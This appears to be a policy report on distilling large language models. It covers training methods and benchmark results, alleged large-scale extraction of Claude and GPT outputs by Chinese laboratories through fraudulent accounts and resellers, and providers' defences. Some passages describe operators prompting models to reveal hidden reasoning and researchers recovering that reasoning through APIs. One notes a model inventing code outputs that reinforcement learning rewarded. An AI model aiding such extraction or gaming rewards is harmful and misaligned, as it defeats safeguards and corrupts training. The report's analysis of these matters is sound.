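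Developers first fine-tune one general model. They then make a copy for each field and train it into a specialist, using reinforcement learning in that field only. Finally, they use the general model as the student. It answers each question, the specialist for that question's field scores every token, and training adjusts the student's parameters to favour the tokens that the specialist scores highly.

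The team compared this with other ways of combining the same skills in Qwen3-30B-A3B, an Alibaba model. On their scale, 0 is the general model before the last stage and 1 is the level of the specialists. Multi-teacher distillation scored 0.94, and reinforcement learning on all the fields together scored 0.88. Fine-tuning on the specialists' text, which is distillation in the looser sense, scored 0.82 and closed only 65% of the gap in software engineering. When Xiaomi applied the method to its 309-billion-parameter MiMo-V2-Flash, the student matched or beat its specialists on five of seven tests. These results come from the method's inventors, but other companies, including DeepSeek and NVIDIA, have also used it for recent models, according to *Beyond Teacher Assignment* (2026).

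Training a student model to match a teacher's output probabilities works much better for merging a developer's own specialist models than for copying a rival's model. Ma and colleagues found that training is stable when the teachers and the student are derived from the same model. A teacher from another company starts with quite different probabilities from the student's, even if its weights are open.

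The method also requires judgement. *Beyond Teacher Assignment* reports that scores from the instruction-following teacher varied 2.3 to 4.4 times as widely as the scores for all fields pooled, while the mathematics scores varied about half as widely, so one field can dominate the training unless the developer rescales the scores. Choosing the right teacher for a question is also hard. In *Learn from Whoever Is Right* (2026), the teacher matched to a question's field was right on only 52.9% of the samples, though at least one teacher was right on 65.7%.

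### Why reasoning traces teach more than answers

A reasoning trace shows a student model every step of a solution, so training can correct the student at each one. Question-and-answer pairs leave the student to work out the method for itself, and the answer to an arithmetic problem may be only one or two tokens long. Javaheri and colleagues cite an estimate that a right-or-wrong reward provides about one bit of information per attempt, while a worked example provides tens to thousands of bits.

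*The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) tested how much training on a stronger model's traces helps a small student, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the student scored 0.76% before fine-tuning, 3.43% after fine-tuning on questions and answers alone, and between 52% and 55% after fine-tuning on traces from Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4 mini.

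The gain was much smaller on MATH, a set of competition problems. The student's score rose from 1.01% to 11.25% after training on questions and answers, and to between 12% and 16% after training on traces. This may be because school problems need only a few steps of arithmetic, which even a small model can do once it has learned to write them down, while competition problems need techniques it never learned in pre-training.

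The jump on GSM8K also overstates the teachers' contribution. Llama-3.2-3B is a base model with no training in answering questions, so almost any suitable training raises its score. Javaheri and colleagues raised its GSM8K score from 0.8% to 40.7% with reinforcement learning alone, without a teacher.

Allouah and colleagues also used an open teacher, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had been trained on outputs from DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. Its students scored about 57% on GSM8K and 15% on MATH, matching or beating most students of the three commercial models. The teacher's quality may matter less here than how much of its reasoning is available for training, because the companies hide or summarise their models' reasoning, while the open model's traces are complete.

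### How much of the teacher a student keeps

The best-known example is from January 2025, when DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. Epoch AI lists the results on MATH, AIME (a mathematics competition for school pupils) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions with four options each).

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
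| 32B student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| 14B student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| 7B student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| 1.5B student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student kept most of R1's score on MATH but scored only nine points above guessing on GPQA. A plausible explanation is that problem-solving methods fit into a small model more easily than knowledge of chemistry and physics does. The largest student also scored nine points below R1 on GPQA. It has nearly as many active parameters as R1, but R1 has about 671 billion parameters in total and can store far more facts.

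Training such a student takes very little compute. Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 requires around 4 billion tokens of data. By the rule of thumb for training compute, fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model on that much text takes about 7.7×10²⁰ FLOP, which the Qatari team's 256 chips could do in about three and a half hours.

The total compute saved by distillation is harder to estimate. Epoch AI estimates a several-fold saving but calls its evidence weak. The Qwen students reached their GPQA scores with several times less pre-training compute than models usually need, and their MATH scores with orders of magnitude less. Because a saving that varies so much between two tests is a poor measure of the saving in general ability, Epoch AI looked for broader evidence. Olmo 3, a fully open American model, beat the best open models of its size on several tests with six times fewer tokens,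 but distillation was only one part of its recipe, so sixfold is an upper limit. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they learned from, and people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. The Olmo 3 saving is in tokens and the OpenAI saving is in parameters, and neither converts neatly into FLOP.

Epoch AI gives four caveats to the estimate. Student models lose capabilities as they get smaller, and Epoch would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller kept the same broad abilities. Distilled models may do well on popular tests and worse elsewhere, particularly at recalling facts. The leading companies can withhold their strongest models from would-be copiers. And teaching a model to reason in many kinds of situation still takes large-scale reinforcement learning, which the developer has to do itself.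 The estimate is also for laboratories that are short of compute. A developer with 35,000 chips has several times more compute, so its useful saving would be in experiments and expertise, which nobody has measured.

### How much distillation still matters

Chinese companies make most of the strong open-weight models, and Anthropic has accused three of them of training on Claude's answers without permission. The dispute over how much the method matters is therefore mostly about how much of China's progress comes from American models.

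Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, argues in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* (August 2026) that developers use a stronger model's text mainly in mid-training and supervised fine-tuning, to get a new behaviour started. They train their own model on roughly a million questions with good answers, and it picks up recurring patterns of wording, which he says is why some Chinese models claim to be Claude. He thinks distillation helps most when a model enters a field that is new to it, and gives the example of CritPt, a physics test on which American models are far ahead. After that start, the developer still has to generate and filter more data and do extensive reinforcement learning before the model comes near GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3.

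He adds that the strongest model is often not the best teacher. Teams building open reasoning datasets have found it hard to switch to stronger teachers, and a smaller model sometimes works better for no obvious reason. He also expects distillation's share of the final result to keep falling. Before developers scaled up reinforcement learning, most of the improvement on a base model came from supervised fine-tuning, the stage that trains on the teacher's text. Much more of the improvement now comes after that stage.

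Kajitsuka and colleagues partly support the point about teachers. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 students of six sizes on traces from different teachers, and most of the students got worse on five mathematics tests. These students could already reason well, and the teacher's writing style may have disrupted what they knew. Distillation usually helped on 15 reasoning tasks chosen because the students were weak at them. When the candidate teachers differed a lot in ability, the stronger one produced students that were as good or better, mostly because it solved more questions and so supplied more usable examples. This is evidence against Lambert's view, but the tasks were narrow and the results mostly came from single runs, whereas he describes complete training recipes, in which a new teacher's data has to fit with everything else.

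Beren Millidge, whose company Zyphra also distils from other models, goes further in a June 2026 essay. He argues that outsiders have oversold distillation and that Chinese progress would not slow much without it. In his view, American companies do the same thing with people by paying experts, through data suppliers such as Scale, Surge and Mercor, to solve problems and write down their reasoning. Chinese companies could hire experts too, but they use models because they are far cheaper and less trouble. The large gains come afterwards, from reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, where the model learns only from its own attempts. DeepSeek showed with an early version of R1 that this can work on a base model without any teacher's traces, though it was less efficient and the results were a little odd.

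Those who argue that distillation has a larger effect want to restrict or replace it. Sequoia Capital says it shortens the expensive last stretch between a strong base model and a near-frontier system, and accounts for a meaningful share of the Chinese models' lead over American open ones. Anthropic has described it as a way to get powerful capabilities much faster and more cheaply than by developing them. In September 2026, three US agencies, including the FBI, issued an advisory about "industrial-scale distillation campaigns" by Chinese companies. Everyone in this argument has an interest in it. Millidge's company distils, Lambert has built open models on synthetic data, Sequoia invests in American competitors, and Anthropic sells access to models that others distil.

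Javaheri and colleagues provide more neutral evidence. They trained small base models on the same set of mathematics questions using reinforcement learning alone, distillation alone, or distillation followed by reinforcement learning. The teacher was nearly always a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that had been trained with reinforcement learning. The table gives average scores on three mathematics tests.

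| Student | Untrained | Distillation only | Reinforcement learning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 24.3% | 35.8% | 40.3% | 41.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 34.5% | 61.1% | 64.6% | 65.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.5% | 71.6% | 72.6% | 73.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.2% | 19.8% | 24.3% | 30.5% |
| Gemma 2B | 10.6% | 13.5% | 14.7% | 21.5% |

Reinforcement learning beat distillation for every student in the table and for seven of the eight models the team tested overall. The exception was a Qwen model specialised in mathematics, which tended to write code and then invent the code's output. Reinforcement learning strengthened this tendency because the invented outputs were often right, while distillation removed it because the teacher never invented outputs.

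Distilling first raised the Qwen students' final scores by only 0.5 to 1.3 points, which may be noise. That fits Millidge's claim that a developer can do without a teacher, but the results for the other two students do not. Without the teacher, the Llama model's final score would have been a fifth lower and the Gemma model's nearly a third lower.

The results for the Llama and Gemma models match Lambert's view that a teacher helps most with what is new to the student. Both started with very low scores, and reinforcement learning needs some correct attempts to reinforce. In a related result, Javaheri and colleagues found that distillation did more than reinforcement learning to raise the chance that at least one of many attempts at a question was right, while reinforcement learning did more to make the first attempt right. This is consistent with the forward KL, which should spread the student's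 probability over more of the answers that a good solver might give.

The experiment does not settle the dispute about China, because it cannot show how training on Claude's traces would affect a model the size of Kimi K3. The students trained with both distillation and reinforcement learning had at most 3 billion parameters, the teacher was also small by current standards, and all the tasks were mathematics. The experiment is evidence against the idea that distillation alone can bring a student close to the frontier, because every student improved further when reinforcement learning followed.

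### Open teachers

A developer can train on a stronger model's outputs without breaking anyone's terms by using an open-weight model whose licence allows it. Sequoia Capital points out that an American laboratory may train on the outputs of a Chinese open model, while the terms for GPT and Claude prohibit using their outputs in the same way.

One example is Inkling, which the American company Thinking Machines released on 15 July 2026 under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, according to its *Inkling Model Card* (2026). The company trained the model from scratch on 45 trillion tokens. It then began post-training with synthetic data from open-weight models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, as weijinresearch reports in *Thinking Machine Lab’s Inkling Model Targets Trust and Flexibility in Open-Source AI*. Thinking Machines published scores for Inkling, Kimi K2.5 and the newer GLM-5.2, some of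 which appear below.

| Test | Inkling | Kimi K2.5 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, text only (expert questions in many fields) | 29.7% | 29.4% | 40.1% |
| GPQA Diamond | 87.2% | 87.9% | 89.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 77.6% | 76.8% | 80.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 63.8% | 51.3% | 82.7% |

Inkling did about as well as its teacher on the first three tests and clearly better on the fourth, so it was not limited to its teacher's level. It was still behind an open model released a month earlier, and Thinking Machines wrote that Inkling was not the strongest model available. The scores don't show how much Kimi contributed, because the company also used reinforcement learning to train several skills.

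Inkling's developer also had to do all of the pre-training, even though it used a teacher model. Inkling has 41 billion active parameters and was trained on 45 trillion tokens, which by the rule of thumb took about 1.1×10²⁵ FLOP, roughly twice the estimate for Kimi K2.5. G42 or Humain could supply that much compute by running 35,000 chips without interruption for about two weeks. However, an experienced team did the work, as with Cursor's Composer.

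For a developer with many chips, an open teacher has practical advantages over a closed one. The open teacher's reasoning traces are complete, and the developer can generate as much text as its chips allow. A possible drawback is that a student can take on its teacher's habits along with its skills, including how it responds to dangerous requests.

### What distillation offers a team with more chips than researchers

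Interconnects calls distillation a shortcut to more compute. A laboratory that cannot buy enough chips can pay for answers from someone else's model, in effect renting the compute behind them. Gulf developers already have abundant compute. A stronger model is useful to them because it can replace some of the experts who would otherwise write the first worked examples in each subject.

Chips can do much of this work. Olmo 3's supervised fine-tuning used about 20 billion tokens. Generating that much text with a model of R1's size takes about 1.5×10²¹ FLOP, which 35,000 chips running at a twentieth of their peak speed could do in about a quarter of an hour. Real projects use far more compute, because they generate many drafts and discard most, or have a model rewrite existing data. Olmo 3's synthetic data took millions of chip-hours, and each million would occupy 35,000 chips for a little over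 a day.

At that price a developer can afford to find a good teacher by trial. It can generate data with ten open models, train a student on each set and keep the best one. This approach makes sense because even experienced teams cannot predict which teacher will work best. Kajitsuka and colleagues advise comparing every student with its own score before distillation, which is easy to do and would catch many of the failures. Multi-teacher distillation also suits such a developer, because the specialists can be trained in parallel and a failed run in one field doesn't damage the others.

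Other parts of the work still depend on people. Lambert considers good questions the hardest thing to get, especially those that come with a carefully designed environment where the model can later practise by reinforcement learning. Millidge lists several difficulties with reinforcement learning: making the environments varied, stopping the model from cheating, coping with unreliable automatic checks, and keeping training stable when many chips work at different speeds. A teacher's traces solve none of these problems, and judging by Javaheri and colleagues' evidence, reinforcement learning produces most of the improvement.

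Distillation is therefore most valuable to such a developer in subjects where its model can do very little. Where an open base model is already competent, a gain of a few points from distillation is likely to disappear once reinforcement learning starts. An open teacher also lags the frontier, as an open base model does, so the developer would have to close the gap with reinforcement learning, which it has few people to lead.

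## When the stronger model is closed: terms, alleged extraction and defences

Open teacher models trail the frontier by months, so a developer that wants newer skills in its training data has to get them from a closed model, usually an American one. The companies that run the strongest models forbid customers to train rival models on their models' outputs. Since February 2026, those companies and the US government have accused Chinese laboratories of doing this on a very large scale, mostly through false accounts.

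### What the terms forbid

OpenAI restricts the use of its models' output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic restricts training competing systems without its permission, according to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. By 2025, Google's Gemini API terms also barred developers from building competing models.

These clauses restrict competition, so whether training on a closed model's outputs breaks the terms depends on what the customer is building. A bank that trains a small program on GPT's answers to sort its own mail is probably not competing with OpenAI, but a state-backed company that trains a general assistant on them probably is. Grading is harder to classify, because a developer can have a closed model score its own model's answers and use the scores in reinforcement learning without copying any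 text. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) counts this kind of grading as part of DeepSeek's alleged campaign. The scores are also outputs, so a developer needs written permission to train on them.

Anthropic also doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere, so a Chinese laboratory that uses Claude breaks the rules even if it never trains a model on the output. The ban doesn't cover a Gulf company with no Chinese parent.

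### Technique, contract, fraud and theft

People use "distillation" for conduct that ranges from routine engineering to crime, so separating the different kinds makes the accusations easier to judge.

| What is at issue | Example | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation as a technique | Google trains its small Gemini Flash models on its larger Gemini models | Nothing: the technique is legal and common |
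| Breach of contract | A customer with an honest account trains a competing model on the answers | The provider can close the account or sue |
| Fraudulent access | A laboratory opens accounts with false names or stolen cards | This can be a crime whatever the laboratory does with the answers |
| Theft of intellectual property | A laboratory takes something that the law protects, such as a trade secret | A court can award damages, and a government can impose sanctions without waiting for a court |

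The Gemini example comes from Toner (2026), a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, who told the US Senate Judiciary Committee that distillation "is not inherently nefarious". Academics often distil large companies' models for research, and most people in the field accept this.

Theft is the hardest accusation to establish. Providers send answers to customers who request them, so it is odd to call those answers stolen, even if a customer later misuses them. Hidden reasoning is a better candidate because companies take active steps to keep it secret, which American trade-secret law requires for protection. The public allegations so far mainly concern breaches of service agreements and do not rest on court findings, as IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* points out.

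### The allegations from February to November 2026

On 23 February, Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had made over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek, the best known of the three. It also described, in general terms, laboratories that used resellers and false identities to hide, and that prompted Claude to write out reasoning it does not normally show.

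Anthropic said it had linked each campaign to a specific laboratory with high confidence. It relied on network addresses, payment patterns and request data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also said other companies had seen some of the same actors. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, nearly half of MiniMax's traffic moved to it within 24 hours. Ordinary customers switch to new models too, so Anthropic's case depends mainly on the account data, which it has not published. Anthropic has long supported limits on chip exports to China and used the report to argue for them.

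In April, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that such campaigns let foreign developers release models that seem to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of what it called the largest known attack of this kind, according to Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June.

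On 8 September, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said in a joint advisory that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. MeriTalk reported that the targets included versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and xAI's Grok. The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). The advisory gave government backing to what companies with a commercial interest had been alleging, but it was a warning to industry, not a court ruling.

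Two days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) named seven laboratories, all in China. Five were also in the agencies' advisory, and the other two were Xiaomi and SenseTime. Anthropic did not name StepFun, which was in the advisory.

| Laboratory | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude, by Anthropic's count |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million |
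| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |
| SenseTime | not given | not given |
| MiniMax | not given | not given |

The totals are far above February's, but they don't measure how much text each laboratory trained on. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as if their own models had written them. Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up text it had already collected. The periods also differ in length, and part of the rise may come from Anthropic's improved detection.

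Anthropic went further in Alibaba's case, saying the transcripts had helped train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. A provider can count the requests that reach its servers, but it seldom sees what a rival does with the answers. It may see more when the rival uses the same model to run its training, as Anthropic says SenseTime did. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), from a Washington think tank that wants America to stay ahead of China, calls Anthropic's earlier counts "provider-reported allegations" that nobody has independently verified. The same caution applies to the September figures.

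OpenAI's more guarded statement of 30 September, *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, describes an attempt, begun in the first week of July, to extract its models' hidden reasoning. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* adds that traffic peaked on 24 and 25 July, with 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users. OpenAI linked the core group to people associated with Moonshot but could not tell whether all the operators were connected, and it said the attempts had not necessarily succeeded.

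The best outside evidence concerns the weakness that these operators were trying to exploit. In early July, independent researchers tested the APIs of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and recovered hidden reasoning, and OpenAI confirmed the problem. The tests show that extraction was possible, but not who did it. According to The Stack, outside researchers have also suggested that Moonshot and Z.ai may have obtained such reasoning, but this is not proof either.

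In October, The Information reported, citing unnamed people with direct knowledge, that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on outputs from GPT-6 Astra to train their latest models, Kimi K3.1 Pro and an upgraded DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. IBTimes UK noted that nobody had published server logs, account records or training data to support the claim, and that none of the three companies had confirmed it. Similar answers from two models would not prove the claim either, since both may have learned from the same public text.

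For a review published in mid-November, Reuters reporters read more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, many of which describe distillation openly. In one paper from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and built 10,750 bilingual examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material for smaller Qwen models.

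These documents are the most reliable evidence because the people who did the work wrote them. They show that Chinese teams trained models on American outputs, and some of that work may have breached OpenAI's terms. They contain no evidence of false accounts or stolen secrets, and the datasets they describe are far smaller than the totals Anthropic alleges.

### What the companies and Beijing reply

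Moonshot denied in July creating Kimi K3 by distillation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the time that it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models. Alibaba and Shanghai Jiao Tong University did not respond to Reuters about its review, and Z.ai did not immediately respond to questions about Anthropic's October claims.

US Commerce Department officials raised the issue with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitment, according to an American official cited by The Straits Times. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that China has since warned of countermeasures if Washington tries to constrain its models. Reuters found no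 government document instructing companies to distil American models, but it did find a January 2026 policy package in which eight agencies supported distillation for use in manufacturing. Chinese developers have recently asked their regulator where ordinary use of foreign models ends and organised collection begins.

### The defences and their claimed effect

Providers have tightened identity checks, trained classifiers to spot coordinated collection, and shared warning signs with each other and with governments. Anthropic tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation so it can act against them together. It also has Claude summarise its reasoning, which makes a copied transcript less useful as training data.

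Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) reports early evidence that the data distillers harvest fell by around 90 to 99%. Anthropic put the false positive rate below 0.1% and said it had banned tens of thousands of accounts, according to *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The Reuters report attributes every figure to Anthropic and cites no outside check.

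The figure is also hard to interpret, because a provider can count only the harvesting that it detects. If a laboratory found a way in that the provider didn't notice, the defence would appear to have succeeded. Outside researchers have confirmed a narrower result, that they could no longer make the same attack work after the three providers acknowledged the July findings.

Whether a cut of 90 to 99% is enough depends on how much text a distiller needs. If each of Alibaba's 151 million alleged exchanges contained 1,000 useful tokens, which is a guess, the total would be 151 billion tokens in three months. A 90% cut would leave 15 billion, well above the roughly 4 billion that Epoch AI thinks it takes to distil DeepSeek's R1, while a 99% cut would leave 1.5 billion. A large campaign might therefore still get enough text at the low end of Anthropic's range but fall short at the high end.

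Stronger defences at one company can also push distillers towards another company's models. Anthropic says Z.ai gave up trying to copy the cyber skills of Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available model, and turned to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because it judged their safeguards weaker. The sources behind the Astra report likewise said that Anthropic's new measures had pushed Chinese laboratories towards OpenAI. Conversations that resellers record and sell are even harder to control, since the provider may see only an ordinary customer.

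### What a Gulf developer would risk

Every laboratory that Anthropic and the US agencies accused in these statements is Chinese, and OpenAI linked the core group in the campaign it described to a Chinese company. None of them named a Gulf developer, but someone in the Gulf could still have trained on a closed model's outputs through an ordinary paid account, which would not resemble the campaigns the providers describe. The Gulf work described so far used open models as teachers. For example, the Qatari team trained Fanar-27B on Qwen's reasoning traces.

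A Gulf developer would have more to lose from US penalties than a Chinese one. In July, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, wrote that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" when Chinese firms' covert distillation became theft of intellectual property. The Entity List is the Commerce Department's register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. Z.ai has been on it since January 2025 and has still released some of the strongest open-weight models, partly because it had already learned to work with few American chips.

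G42 and Humain have built their plans around those chips, and both depend on American companies as customers or partners in their data centres. The Commerce Department could let G42's exemption lapse or revoke Humain's licence without proving theft in court, and an American partner could leave over an accusation alone. Even a modest breach of contract could therefore do a Gulf developer harm that far outweighs the value of the answers.

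A developer with few researchers may also rely on the same closed models to write code and run experiments, so an organisation-wide account ban would stop that work along with the distillation.

Privacy is also a concern for a state-backed company. Anthropic learned enough from relayed requests to describe a user, probably affiliated with the Chinese military, who was analysing surveillance footage from Chengdu and thought the request had gone to Kimi. A developer that passed data from a Gulf ministry or its contractors to an American model could expose their work in the same way.

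### Licensed distillation and gated models

The terms leave room for a lawful version of this approach, since Anthropic's restriction applies to training without its permission and OpenAI's has exceptions. In October 2024, OpenAI introduced a narrow form of it, a service that let customers train OpenAI's smaller models on the outputs of its larger ones. The trained models stayed on OpenAI's servers, so customers got cheaper models to use but not the weights.

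A developer that wanted to own the student would have to negotiate a separate agreement. It could ask for training text, with complete reasoning, in subjects where its model is weak, and offer money or data-centre capacity in return. The American company would have good reason to refuse, because it would be helping a competitor and could not be sure that its safeguards would carry over to the student. If it agreed, it might insist on testing the model before release or on keeping the weights private. A limited licence, such as one for Arabic legal or medical work, would be easier to negotiate than one for a general assistant.

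Developers can also buy examples that don't come from a model. Interconnected, a blog on technology and China, argues that some Chinese laboratories distil mainly because China has no equivalent of American data suppliers such as Scale, Surge and Mercor. Its author visited most of the leading Chinese laboratories and heard one team complain that local suppliers' work was too poor to use. A Gulf developer can try to hire the American suppliers directly. Expert-written data costs more, but a rich developer can afford it, and it carries no risk of a dispute over a closed model's terms.

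Providers are keeping some of their strongest models from the public. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview only to selected users, and by September it had seen no attempt to distil either. A distiller can copy only models it can query, so the best teacher available to it is older or weaker than the frontier model. Interconnected expects the effect on Chinese laboratories to be temporary, because independent laboratories could build up other sources of data and those inside large technology companies already have such sources.

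The same limit applies to a Gulf developer that follows every rule. If it can't use the strongest closed models, its practical choice is to license an older one or run an open teacher on its own chips, and the licensed model may not be better by enough to justify the price. Anthropic thinks trusted-access programmes are the only safe way to offer frontier biological capabilities, because they let it check who the user is and what the work is for. Joining one would not help the developer much, because permission to use a model for that work would not include permission to train on its answers.

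## Hiring teams abroad and using AI agents as researchers

An open base model or an open teacher model saves a developer part of the work, but someone still has to run the reinforcement learning, find out why a run failed and decide what to try next. A developer that lacks such people can hire them, usually from abroad. Since 2026 it has also been able to give some of their work to AI agents, language models that carry out long tasks by writing code, running it and reading the results.

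### What weights and papers leave out

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people carry and that papers and code do not fully convey. A model's weights result from thousands of decisions, but nobody can tell from the weights which alternatives the team tried and dropped. A paper usually gives the settings of the run that worked, but it seldom describes the failed runs or the early signs that persuaded the team to stop one of them. Companies keep some of this knowledge secret, and some is never written down because experienced researchers apply it without thinking.

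In *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a test of skill at designing experiments, the strongest human experts used their first experiment to measure how much the score changed by chance from run to run, and later ignored any single-run gain smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, working on the same tasks, rarely repeated an experiment. A team that doesn't measure this variation can spend weeks building on gains that were only noise.

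Skilled teams can often reproduce a result without being told how it was achieved. Epoch AI points out that a small group of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, although DeepMind had published little about it. Several laboratories also produced their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI releasing o1, the first one. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek's version, R1, took 4×10²⁴ FLOP, and guesses, speculatively, that o1 took ten times as much. Followers who know that something is possible can put all their effort into that one goal, which saves them much of the search.

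Both examples involve people who were already good at this kind of work. They show that an experienced team can manage without the inventors' explanations, but they offer little reassurance to a developer without such a team.

### Four ways to bring in a team

The simplest way to hire abroad is to recruit individuals. Epoch AI puts the pay of junior research scientists at roughly $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, against $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. A hundred people at the American rate would cost $35 million a year, while renting 35,000 chips would cost about $770 million a year at $2.50 an hour each, the price Jaffe and Sherburn use for an H100. A Gulf company could therefore easily match junior salaries. Senior people cost far more, and many of them care about who their colleagues would be. Epoch notes that most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there,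 and suspects that pay is only part of the reason.

If a recruit leaves, the developer keeps the code, the data, the written records and whatever colleagues learned by working with the recruit. Colleagues may have learned very little if the recruit was the only person who had led a large run. A single hire brings only part of what a laboratory knows. Someone who ran pre-training, for example, may know little about how the data team chose its sources.

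A developer can instead open a laboratory where the researchers already live, as the three-city institute behind Abu Dhabi's K2 models has done. Staff don't have to move their families or give up a residence permit that took years to get, and the laboratory can hire groups of people who already work well together. But rivals in the same city can also hire them away, and most of the know-how builds up abroad. If the laboratory closed, the head office would keep the weights and the code but might have nobody who could improve them. Rotating staff between sites would reduce that risk. A laboratory in the United States also has to follow American export rules, which can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreign colleague as an export.

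Buying a company brings in a working team along with its code, data and records of failed runs. The buyer keeps those records even if the staff resign, which they can do, and retention payments usually last only a few years. A foreign buyer of an American company may face a security review by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States. The Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, has asked the US government to clarify how its investment rules apply to Gulf states and to speed up their cases.

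Gulf funds have also bought stakes in foreign AI companies without taking them over. *AI, the Gulf, and the US* (Soliman, 2026) lists the Saudi sovereign fund's investment in Luma AI and the investments in xAI by Abu Dhabi's MGX and Qatar's sovereign fund. Soliman thinks such stakes give Gulf states insight into new technology and open the way to collaboration. But a shareholder has no automatic right to a company's methods and cannot assign the company's researchers to its own projects.

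The fourth way is a partnership with a foreign developer. In February 2025, for example, Qatar signed a five-year agreement with the American company Scale AI to develop AI tools for its public systems. A partnership can produce a working product quickly, but it probably leaves the local developer with the least expertise, because the partner's staff do the hardest work and then leave. A developer that wants to learn from a partnership should ask for more than the finished weights. It could ask for the logs of failed runs and for its own staff to share responsibility for the training.

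### What Meta's money bought

Meta tried several of these methods at once. In June 2025 it paid about $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI, whose chief executive, Alexandr Wang, moved to Meta to lead a new laboratory. Meta also made very large offers to researchers at rival companies. About nine months after the laboratory opened, Meta released Muse Spark, which nearly matched OpenAI's best model.

This is the best available evidence that a company with plenty of chips can buy its way back towards the frontier. But Meta already had the engineers, data and software behind Llama, while a Gulf developer would have to build much of that as it recruited. Many of Meta's new researchers could also change employers without changing cities. Nobody knows how well Meta's existing staff would have done with the same chips and another nine months.

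One good release also doesn't keep a developer near the frontier. By November 2026 the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index was 19 points above Muse Spark's, so a developer that had released nothing since April would have been more than a year behind at the recent rate of progress. Keeping the team is therefore as important as hiring it.

### Researchers in the Gulf

The UAE's pool of AI talent grew by 121% between 2019 and 2025 but was still small compared with those of the global leaders, according to Imran Zualkernan of the American University of Sharjah in Fast Company Middle East's *Can the Gulf become an AI builder, not just a buyer?*. That is growth of about 14% a year. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, cites an estimate that staff numbers at AI laboratories have grown by roughly 140% a year since late 2022. The laboratory figure also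 includes sales and office staff, but the difference in growth rates is too large for that to explain all of it.

Zualkernan does not think the region can realistically match the United States or China across all of AI. Chiara Spina, a professor at the business school INSEAD, told the same magazine that the biggest constraint was talent, above all people with experience connecting research to large-scale deployment. Saudi Arabia's King Abdullah University of Science and Technology and Abu Dhabi's Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence train young researchers, and the Middle East Institute recommends also recruiting from Egypt, Jordan, Syria and Iraq. These measures would enlarge the pool of graduates, but few new graduates have led a large training run.

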